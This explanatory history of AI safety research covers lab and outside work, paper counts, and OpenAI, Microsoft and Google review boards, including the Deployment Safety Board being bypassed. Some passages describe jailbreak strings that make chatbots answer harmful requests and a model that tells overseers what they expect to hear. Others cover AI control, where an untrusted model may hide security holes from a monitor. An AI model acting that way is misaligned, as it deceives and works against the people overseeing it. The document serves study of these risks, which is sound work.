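Splitting tasks, debating and marking steps are all ways to make the human supervisor more capable. The Superalignment team asked what would happen if the supervisor stayed weaker than the model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. The large model might copy the mistakes, or it might work out the intended task and do better than the small model.

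They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

(weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's score, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's score after learning from the small one, and "ceiling" is the large model's score after learning from correct answers. If these are 60, 72 and 80, the result is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12/20, or 0.6, which means the large model closed 60% of the gap between the small model's score and the ceiling.

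On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when an extra training term rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. Adding two models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, helped on chess but made little difference on the language tasks.

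The third test matters most because it used the data behind ChatGPT's reward models. The student had to predict which of two replies people would prefer, and it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without improvements, ordinary human feedback will probably work poorly on models far more capable than people.

As the researchers acknowledged, the comparison with people is also imperfect. GPT-4 had read a vast amount of human writing, so it had already seen good answers to many of these tasks. A superhuman system may have no examples of superhuman work to draw on. It may also be much better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's, and could then learn to tell people what they expect to hear.

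Still, the setup costs little to run and needs no human labellers, and other researchers soon adopted it. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines several weak teachers into a better one. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well the student can do. It finds that the teacher has to be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train on the teacher's labels for too long. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) is about how to choose the teacher. OpenAI dissolved the team five months after publishing its research, but others have continued the work.

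### Looking inside the network

Olah's group tried to understand how networks work internally. In *Zoom in*, Olah and colleagues (2020) made three claims about networks that recognise images. The first is that networks contain meaningful features, such as a neuron that responds to curves. The second is that the connections between features form circuits a person can read. For example, a neuron that detects cars responds to windows above and wheels below. The third, for which they had the least evidence, is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

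They also found that, further into the network, the car feature is spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because of this mixing, which they called superposition, you can't simply label each neuron. Tracing a circuit also took careful work by hand, and it wasn't clear how anyone would do it for a very large model. Olah later took the programme to Anthropic, which was still tracing circuits in 2025, now in a commercial language model.

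In 2023 Steven Bills, William Saunders, Leike and others at OpenAI tried to automate part of interpretability research by using GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Each explanation's score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activity, with 1 for a perfect match.

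Some explanations scored well, but most scored poorly, as you would expect if many neurons have several unrelated functions that a single sentence can't describe. Even a high-scoring explanation describes only which text activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the model's output.

### Policy reports

OpenAI's policy staff also published research, usually with many people from outside the company. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) looked at how criminals and governments could use AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda. It covered the deliberate harm that *Concrete Problems* had left out, and suggested that researchers should sometimes assess the risks of a result before publishing it. Brundage, who was still at Oxford, led the paper with Shahar Avin of Cambridge, and the contributors from OpenAI included Clark and Amodei.

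By 2020 Brundage was at OpenAI and led *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how outsiders could check a company's claims about its own systems. Its suggestions included independent audits, red-teaming, rewards for people who report safety problems, and a shared record of incidents. Neither report bound OpenAI to do anything, and both involved too many institutions to be credited to OpenAI alone.

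### The same people built GPT

Credit is even harder to assign when the same people did both kinds of work. Amodei co-wrote the papers that introduced GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. He also co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models' errors fall smoothly and predictably as developers use larger models, more data and more computing. That gave companies a reason to expect that spending much more on a model would pay off. Jeff Wu co-wrote all three papers, as well as the studies on book summaries, written criticisms and weak teachers. Ziegler, Askell and Clark also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

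GPT-3 and the scaling laws were capabilities research, even if the motive was safety. An author list doesn't show who did what, and some of the safety researchers listed may have worked mainly on GPT-3's risks. They may also have seen scaling as part of making AI safe, because you can't study the problems of powerful models without having one. The book summaries needed GPT-3, and the tests of step-by-step checking and weak teachers needed GPT-4.

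*Let's Verify Step by Step* could count as either safety or capabilities research. It trained a model to favour reasoning that people had checked, and it also made GPT-4 better at maths. Anyone counting OpenAI's safety output has to decide how to classify such papers and whether to subtract anything for GPT-3, so two careful people could reach very different totals from the same publications.

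## How did work inside the labs compare with work outside them?

Researchers at universities and nonprofits also worked on AI safety in these years, usually with less money and without access to the largest models. They sometimes reached an important idea before DeepMind or OpenAI did. The labs' clearest advantage was that they could put safety methods into widely used products.

### What the outside groups produced

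MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit, mostly did mathematics. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues there published "Logical Induction", which is about being unsure of things you could in principle work out. For example, whether the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 is already fixed, but until you have done the calculation, a 10% probability is reasonable. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes you already know everything that follows from what you know.

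Garrabrant and colleagues treated beliefs as prices. If a share pays $1 when a mathematical claim is true, pricing it at 10 cents means giving the claim a 10% chance. Traders, which are fast computer programs, look for mistakes in the prices. The prices are good enough if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The team proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, but theirs is far too slow for practical use. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), MIRI later moved away from this kind of theory because it doubted that significant results would come in time.

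Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley in 2016. That year Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell published "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning". They described a game in which a person and a robot have the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to find out by watching and asking.

The same four researchers used this uncertainty to analyse off switches. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets a person who knows the plan's value decide, the person stops the bad plans and the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if u is the plan's value,

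average of max(u, 0) ≥ max(average of u, 0)

so the robot never loses by leaving the switch in the person's hands. That changes if the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which beats going ahead only when e is below 40%. A robot that is certain of the plan's value has nothing to gain from deferring. DeepMind's work on interruptions from the same year aimed at a robot that learned as though interruptions would never happen. The Berkeley group gave the robot a reason to want them, which seems the more promising idea for a system clever enough to understand its own off switch.

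Many university researchers worked on robustness. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial programs that guess gender from faces were less accurate for people with darker skin. In 2023 Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues used openly available models to find odd strings of characters that make a chatbot answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on some commercial chatbots whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see.

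Two more groups began work in 2021. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to build a filter that would never let a language model write about someone getting hurt. People searched for passages that got past the filter, and the researchers added these to its training data. The added training made new failures harder to find but did not eliminate them. Daniel Ziegler, who led the Redwood study, had earlier led OpenAI's first experiments with human feedback on language.

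Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose first report was about "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose an AI system guards a diamond that a person monitors through a camera. A thief steals the diamond and sticks a photograph of it over the lens. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but people who see the photograph will reward it for saying that all is well. A system that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that predicts what people will believe whenever people can check correctly, so ordinary feedback can't distinguish the two. ARC described the problem precisely but did not solve it.

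### Counting papers

Three attempts to measure this work differ in what they include. From 2016 to 2021 a pseudonymous reviewer wrote a yearly guide for donors that compared each group's research with its budget. The reviewer gave opinions on individual papers, so the guide took some account of quality. But it mostly left out outreach, covered only a sample of CHAI's large output, and listed joint papers under the first author's organisation. By 2021 the reviewer also had many conflicts of interest and could not disclose all of them.

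Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) lists about 360 papers, reports and books from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations that worked at least partly on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They tried to make the list complete. The largest contributors of technical papers included both university groups (CHAI and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute) and labs (DeepMind and OpenAI).

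The 17 organisations produced 73 technical papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020. With everyone else's papers included, the totals were 92 and 82, so the share from elsewhere grew from about a fifth to almost two fifths. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop in 2020 and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. They had probably not yet found some recent papers, and researchers may have been writing more blog posts, which these totals exclude.

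Their most important rule was to leave out any paper that someone would probably have written even without worrying about transformative AI. This makes sense for helping donors find people who share their concerns, but it excludes much university research on robustness, including many papers on inputs designed to fool a system. A count of all useful safety research, whatever its motive, would include more university work.

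Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted 80 safety papers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic between January 2022 and July 2024. They covered only these three companies, so their count can't show whether companies did more safety research than outsiders. They included a paper if a company's website listed it as research or its first author worked there. They also searched titles for particular words to find papers that weren't on the websites.

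IAPS's method missed a lot of research. Its first total of 61 papers was too low because faulty code had left some out. In the comments under *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said the corrected list still missed about half of the company's interpretability output. This was partly due to how IAPS defined a paper. It counted Anthropic's short research updates because Anthropic's website described them as papers, but left out DeepMind blog posts of a similar standard. Oscar Delaney replied that his team preferred to follow each company's own labels, which is consistent but favours companies that use the word "paper" freely.

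Both labs and outsiders also kept some work to themselves. A company may not want to help its competitors, and publishing a defence against attacks can show attackers how to get around it. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay unpublished for that reason. MIRI had a policy of not publishing by default. Apart from a few blog posts, its only 2020 entries in Riedel and Deibel's database were papers that had already circulated for years. People outside a group therefore can't tell whether a low publication count means it did little or did a lot in private.

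### Citations

Citation counts are available for most formal papers, but they measure how much people discuss a paper rather than how much it helps. Riedel and Deibel compared citation counts to popularity on Twitter. Papers on the edge of the field, such as those on interpretability or self-driving cars, can top the rankings because many more people work on those subjects.

Citations probably also favour the labs. People with little interest in safety cite a paper about a famous model because they use the model. Much of the outside discussion took place on forums, whose posts Google Scholar doesn't count. Of the 358 web pages in the 2020 database, 161 came from three forums. These pages were a haphazard selection, but they show that a ranking by citations can leave out a lot.

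Stein-Perlman also wanted people to score the companies' papers for quality. The project, *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, stalled largely because it would have been hard to find scorers, since judging 80 technical papers well takes a lot of expert time. As a result, the comparisons people use still rest mostly on counts and personal opinion.

### Products and budgets

Methods developed inside the labs were adopted much more than those developed outside them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback became part of ChatGPT, while logical induction, which came from outside the labs, wasn't used in chatbots. But this difference reflects access as well as quality, because a company can put its own researchers' methods straight into its products and a university can't.

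Researchers outside the labs also influenced deployed systems. Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans of Oxford wrote TruthfulQA with Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, and OpenAI used it to test InstructGPT. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford found a simpler way to train models on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

Their starting point was the formula for the best policy under OpenAI's KL penalty. Turned around, it gives the reward that a language model's behaviour implies:

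r = β × log(π / ρ) + c

As before, π is the new model's probability for an answer, ρ is the original model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. The constant c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Predictions about which of two answers people prefer depend only on the difference between their rewards, so c cancels out. Developers can put this expression into the usual formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

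Direct preference optimization infers an answer's reward from how much more or less likely the new model is to give it than the old one, scaled by a constant, β. If β is 0.1, and the new model has made answer A ten times as likely as before and left answer B unchanged, A's implied reward is higher than B's by 0.1 × log(10), or 0.23. This is equivalent to predicting that 56% of people will prefer A. If more than 56% do, training makes A more likely still. The method is much simpler than reinforcement learning, and Meta and the French company Mistral soon used it. A university had clearly improved on a method from the labs, though it relied on their theory and the same kind of data.

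Cost per researcher is hard to compare because neither lab seems to have published what its safety research cost. Outside the labs, in 2020, MIRI spent about $7.5 million, CHAI about $1.65 million and the nonprofit Ought, which studied how to split hard tasks into easy ones, about $1.2 million. CHAI published a lot for that amount, but the figure probably leaves out some of what universities and other funders paid its professors and students. MIRI's cost per published paper would be very high, but that measure leaves out the value of its unpublished work.

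Salaries were generally lower outside the labs. When a Berkeley nonprofit decided in about 2021 to pay within 30% of market rates, its donors' reviewer thought it was the first such organization to do so. Teams could also be very small. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* lists one project with about two full-time people and another with four to six. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* suggests judging the size of different efforts by their funding and staff numbers. That may be better than counting papers, but it doesn't show what the funding produced.

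Delaney and colleagues focused on companies that train models using tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation. No outside group with CHAI's budget could have trained such a model, however little its researchers cost.

### Did the labs do what only they could do?

One defence of embedded teams is that they did research nobody else could, which is true of some of their best-known work. InstructGPT used requests from OpenAI's customers, and the studies of weak teachers and step-by-step checking needed GPT-4. A university could not have run DeepMind's tests on Gopher at the time either.

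A university could have done much of the labs' early work. The 2017 experiments on human feedback were inexpensive, DeepMind's gridworlds were tiny, its work on influence diagrams was mostly theoretical, and OpenAI tested debate on small images. The labs may have made a valuable contribution by hiring people who wanted to do this work and giving them time for it, but that doesn't mean the work required a lab.

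An outside group was the first to study goal misgeneralization, in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and three colleagues published their experiments in May 2021 through AI Safety Camp, which brings together people who want to start working in AI safety. DeepMind's paper on the same problem came out more than a year later. The camp spent $29,665 in all of 2021, not counting participants' unpaid time. Among DeepMind's additions, the examples from large language models did benefit from the work being done inside a lab.

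Outsiders also posed problems that the labs then took up. After ARC's report on latent knowledge, Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley published a method in 2022 that uses no human labels to find what a language model represents as true. DeepMind researchers studied the difficulties with such methods in 2023, and Burns later led OpenAI's study of using weak models to train stronger ones.

Delaney and colleagues thought universities were well suited to interpretability research, since better techniques don't always require the largest models. Of the company papers they found on the subject, Anthropic wrote 12. They give the total for the three companies as 17 in one place and 19 in another, so their list includes only five or seven papers from DeepMind and OpenAI together, though Conmy's complaint suggests the real number was higher.

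### Did they neglect work that wouldn't sell?

Delaney and colleagues also assessed how much each kind of research would make a company's products more useful. The table summarizes their assessments and gives the number of papers they found from the three companies.

| Area | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Yes, a great deal |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirectly |
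| Robustness | 10 | Yes, for high-stakes uses |
| Testing for dangerous properties | 9 | Perhaps, as a by-product |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Could make them less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Yes, significantly |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Unlikely soon |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Only by allowing wider use |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study | 1 | Very little |
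| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Yes, as agents spread |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Only by allowing wider use |

The largest category has the most obvious commercial value. Even within it, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods with quick benefits, such as refinements of RLHF, and to do less on speculative ones such as debate. But commercial value doesn't predict the rest of the table very well. Only three papers were mainly about honest AI, which would be extremely valuable to a company, while interpretability was the second-largest category despite its uncertain benefits.

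The two zeros are also misleading. DeepMind had published research on how AI systems cooperate, including a set of tests called Melting Pot, but the count left out some of it because the title lacked the search terms or the first author worked elsewhere. Research on control had barely begun. Redwood published the first paper to use that name in December 2023, less than eight months before the count ended.

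AI control is the best example of an outside group leading on something the labs had not pursued under that name. Most safety research tries to make models trustworthy, but Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood asked how to use a model safely when it might be working against its users. In one of their methods, a powerful but untrusted model writes code, a weaker, trusted model looks for hidden security holes, and people review whatever it flags. The method resembles the labs' earlier work on using models to help people check answers, but it makes a more pessimistic assumption about the model being checked.

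Delaney and colleagues' main example of removing dangerous knowledge also comes from outside the labs. Nathaniel Li and colleagues (2024) reduced a model's score to little better than chance on questions related to biological weapons and hacking, with only small losses on ordinary tests. Google DeepMind also ran a competition on the general problem, which attracted more than a thousand teams.

The accusation of neglect is least fair for the early years. Between 2016 and 2020, DeepMind published research on off switches and incentives, and OpenAI published research on debate, none of it tied to a product. By 2022 the work had shifted towards methods that improved chatbots. Commercial pressure may partly explain the shift, but chatbots had also become the most capable systems available, which safety researchers would want to study anyway.

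Companies may be reluctant to research some areas because of what they could find. If a company builds a deceptive model and shows that standard training doesn't fix it, regulators may take notice, and the company may find it harder to deny in court that it knew of the risk. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that the effect depends on the results, because failing to produce a deceptive model would be reassuring. Anthropic researchers pioneered this work anyway, so these concerns clearly don't always deter companies.

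### Since 2024

In October 2024 Greenblatt commented under the same post that outside research as a whole was competitive with the labs' and had probably contributed more to safety. He said he was weighing the quality of research intended to improve safety, because he thought counting papers was a poor strategy. Greenblatt knew the field well, but he worked at Redwood and so had a stake in the answer. The donors' reviewer, by contrast, wrote in 2021 that more and more of the best work was taking place inside companies.

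Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that work inside the labs has become harder to separate from work outside them. Dragan, who had helped write Berkeley's 2016 paper on learning what people want, was by then at Google DeepMind. The company also took advice from Redwood on its safety framework. People outside OpenAI were continuing its work on debate and weak teachers.

Larger data sets may eventually give a firmer answer. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It defines safety and reliability research broadly, so it could count university work that Riedel and Deibel would have excluded. But it leaves out independent nonprofits such as Redwood and ARC, where several ideas that the labs later adopted began.

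## Which review bodies could stop a release?

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all had committees that reviewed AI systems, and some could hold a system back. Between 2016 and 2023, the committees turned down some customers' projects and restricted some products. No public record from those years shows one of them permanently blocking a company's main language model. The body closest to that decision was the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review models before deployment. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from complaints that people bypassed it.

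| Body | Dates | Members | Power over releases | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Promised in 2014 | Never published | Reportedly, control of any AGI | None |
| DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee | Active by 2022 | DeepMind staff from several fields | Reviewed projects and papers | No public refusal |
| Google's external advisory council | March–April 2019 | Eight outsiders | Advice only | None; it never met |
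| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | After the 2023 merger | Senior staff | Reviews projects against Google's AI principles | No public refusal |
| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | After the 2023 merger | Led by Shane Legg | Recommends safety measures | No public refusal |
| Microsoft's Aether committee | From 2017 | Microsoft researchers, engineers and managers | Advice to top executives | Microsoft refused some sales |
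| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | From 2019 | Led by Natasha Crampton | Sets rules and reviews sensitive uses | Limited access to a voice-copying product |
| Deployment Safety Board | Active by winter 2022, on most accounts | OpenAI and Microsoft staff | Approval expected before deployment | Approved one of three GPT-4 enhancements |
| OpenAI's board of directors | From 2015 | Varied | Could dismiss the chief executive; from December 2023, could also overrule a release | Dismissed Altman for five days in 2023 |
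| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | From December 2023 | OpenAI staff | Recommendations to management | No public refusal |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | From May 2024 | Four directors, after September 2024 | Can delay a release | Not disclosed |

### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders negotiated some safeguards with Google before selling it the company. The two sides signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, according to 9to5Google's summary of an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*. Under the agreement, an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board, but all three founders were rumoured to be members.

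If the contract worked as described, no other safety body of the period had as strong a legal right. But the right applied only to AGI, which DeepMind did not have. Someone would first have had to decide that a system counted as AGI, and Google might have disagreed. The reported terms gave the board no say over the ordinary products that Google built from DeepMind's research.

DeepMind's founders wanted more independence than this and tried to negotiate a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control the technology they were working on. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks had ended, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by Slashdot (2021). He said an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

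DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. DeepMind had wanted a body that could say no to Google. Google's senior executives can stop a release, and product managers may find them harder to ignore than outside ethicists, but those executives were unlikely to block a launch the company badly wanted.

### Reviews at Google

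Google's best-known attempt to get outside advice was the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it announced on March 26, 2019. The council could only have given advice, and it planned to meet four times that year. Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James's appointment because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google cancelled the council on April 4, before its first meeting.

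Google's internal reviews had more effect. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had spent weeks discussing whether to help a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to, and had declined. It had also blocked features for reading people's emotions. These decisions had a cost, since a customer was ready to pay. However, they concerned particular uses of AI, and a company can refuse one of those without giving up much. Holding back a general-purpose model is much more expensive, especially when a competitor has just released one, as had happened when Google's reviewers assessed its chatbot Bard in 2023.

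In 2022 DeepMind described its own Institutional Review Committee as a multidisciplinary group that met every two weeks to assess projects, papers and collaborations. When DeepMind was deciding how to release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, it also consulted more than 30 outside experts on subjects such as biosecurity, then made the predictions freely available. The committee met far more often than Google's external council would have, and it could raise a problem while a project was still under way. DeepMind has not published a list of projects that the committee stopped or changed, so outsiders can't tell how often it disagreed with the researchers.

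After DeepMind merged with Google Brain in April 2023, the Responsibility and Safety Council took on this kind of review for the combined company. Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who ran the company's work on responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures.

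Under the 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework, a governance body such as one of these two councils has to approve the company's plan for dealing with a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability. This requirement is closer to a veto than an advisory role would be. But the councils' members still work for Google, and outsiders wouldn't necessarily find out if they rejected a plan.

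### Microsoft's committees

Microsoft is relevant because it put OpenAI's models into its own products. In 2017 it set up the Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee to advise its leaders on difficult uses of AI. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead the committee, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of its advice. He did not name the customers, so the amount is hard to check.

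Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019 under Natasha Crampton, turned this kind of advice into company rules. Employees had to report sensitive projects to it for review. One was a product that could imitate a person's voice from recordings. The product had good uses, such as giving a voice to someone losing theirs, but it could also help a fraudster. The review led Microsoft to sell it only to customers whose plans the company had approved.

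A third group at Microsoft, the ethics and society team, helped engineers apply the company's principles while designing products. It had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, the month OpenAI launched GPT-4. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of an October 2022 meeting in which a vice president said Microsoft's top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly.

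Formal review continued after Microsoft cut the ethics and society team, because the team had no veto and the company kept its Office of Responsible AI. But Microsoft lost people who might have noticed problems before a product reached the reviewers. The team had already warned that an image generator could hurt artists by copying their styles. According to Platformer, Microsoft began testing the product without adopting the team's suggested measures.

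### Three enhancements, one approval

The DSB was supposed to combine Microsoft's and OpenAI's reviews by having members from both companies examine a new OpenAI model for serious risks before either deployed it. In principle, this gave Microsoft's reviewers a say over OpenAI's models and OpenAI's reviewers a say over Microsoft's use of them. Neither company seems to have published the board's rules or a full list of its members, so it isn't clear what happened when the two sides disagreed.

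Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described two episodes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about Altman. In the first, in the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was then preparing. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the DSB had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account.

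The directors did not review models themselves. They relied on the DSB to do that and on Altman to tell them the result. The mistaken report that the DSB had approved three changes gave them no reason to ask about any of them. A director who knew that it had approved only one would have wanted to know whether it had rejected the other two or not yet reviewed them, and whether OpenAI would release them anyway.

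The episode also suggests that the DSB did not approve everything automatically, since at some point it had approved only one of the three enhancements. This is modest evidence of real scrutiny, but delayed paperwork could also explain it. Hagey's account, as summarised, doesn't show whether OpenAI changed or dropped anything as a result.

### The test in India

In the second episode, in late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India, using an early version of GPT-4 that had not been through the DSB. In Hagey's account, Altman also failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the test. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) lists both this omission and the mistaken report on GPT-4 as things that damaged the directors' trust in him.

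Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. He said the DSB learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the chatbot more widely. His knowledge was partly second-hand, since colleagues had told him that the test lacked approval. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft acknowledged that some of the results had come from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the DSB had not reviewed the test beforehand.

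Microsoft also claimed in its first reply that a "predecessor" of the DSB had approved its GPT-4 products before they launched in early 2023. Hagey writes that the joint board was making decisions the previous winter. The two companies may have had an informal arrangement that they later gave a name and firmer rules. If so, Microsoft's staff might have been less sure in 2022 about what they had to submit, which would make the lapse more understandable. The companies would also have been preparing to release their most powerful model before they had finished deciding how to review it.

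The immediate harm was probably small, since the reports from India were of a rude, argumentative chatbot and the test reached far fewer users than a full launch would have. But small tests are the easiest to review, because the companies lose little by waiting. Whatever Microsoft called the exercise, users in India had already received the new Bing's model, and a board that learns of a test from users' complaints can at best limit the next one.

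### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and updated version of GPT-4, on November 6, 2023. A review board needs a rule for deciding when an update like this requires a new review, because reviewing every small adjustment would take a lot of time, and reviewing only models with a new number would let large changes through. Someone who isn't in a hurry to launch the model should apply the rule.

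Mira Murati testified in 2026 that, when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) that when a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and writes that when Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, he told her he had not said this.

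Tasha McCauley, a director until late 2023, also accused Altman of misleading people about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* relayed Business Insider's report of her testimony. Murati's evidence is stronger because Altman made the statement to her directly. It is still only one side's account of a conversation, and Altman could have misunderstood the lawyer.

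Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He told David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofit governance, that he expected to prove this. Schizer said that, if it was true, the directors should not have tolerated it, even if the model turned out to be safe. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer was giving an opinion about assumed facts, so his answer supports the principle that a review matters in itself but is not evidence that OpenAI skipped one.

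### What the directors knew

OpenAI's directors had more power than anyone else overseeing the company, because they could dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, eleven days after OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. Most employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

According to Fortune (2024), Toner explained the decision that year by saying that Altman had spent years withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying outright. In court she said she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026) reported that Toner wasn't surprised, because she was used to the directors not being well informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication over ChatGPT. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is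 the mother of four of his children, so her evidence needs some caution, but it fits with Toner's on this point.

Toner also thought reviewers had a hard technical job. She compared making AI models to alchemy, since developers put things together and see what happens, and said there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety. She described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash". So even a board that saw every model in time would have had to rely on poor tests.

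None of this means the directors dismissed Altman because they thought a particular model was dangerous. Toner said their main worry was his leadership, including his habit of attributing statements to people who hadn't made them. McCauley cited his resistance to oversight, "repeated crisis events", and the directors' real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them. She thought this mattered more because the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

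### Testimony and verdict

Much of this evidence became public in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and others came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk claimed the defendants had betrayed OpenAI's founding purpose as a nonprofit. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to WTOP News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Witnesses still discussed safety reviews because the reviews were relevant to whether Altman had been honest with the board and whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

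In 2024 Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that the company had shifted its focus from research towards commercial products during her years there. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than the ones they replaced. A director who doesn't understand a risk is unlikely to delay a product because of it, so who sits on a review body matters as well as what its rules allow.

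OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether developing AI required enormous computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied under its deals with OpenAI. She agreed that commercial products needed it but thought the mission did not necessarily need it. The two companies' dependence on each other was a problem for the DSB. OpenAI needed Microsoft's computing power and Microsoft needed OpenAI's models, so neither had much reason to fall out with the other over a missed review.

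Murati's evidence about Altman was mixed. She said that he had created chaos, set executives against one another and sometimes deceived her. But her stated concern was that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", which is a complaint more about management than about the danger of any model. She also wanted him to remain chief executive, and had asked the directors for a fuller explanation of why they were removing him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported her saying that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". So a person can believe Altman misled her about a safety review and still think dismissing him was the wrong response.

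OpenAI had answered the former directors two years earlier. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, the review rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. That finding answers the claim that a dangerous product forced the directors to act, which Toner did not make. It is a weaker answer to her complaint, because directors need accurate reports to oversee safety, whether or not the product is dangerous.

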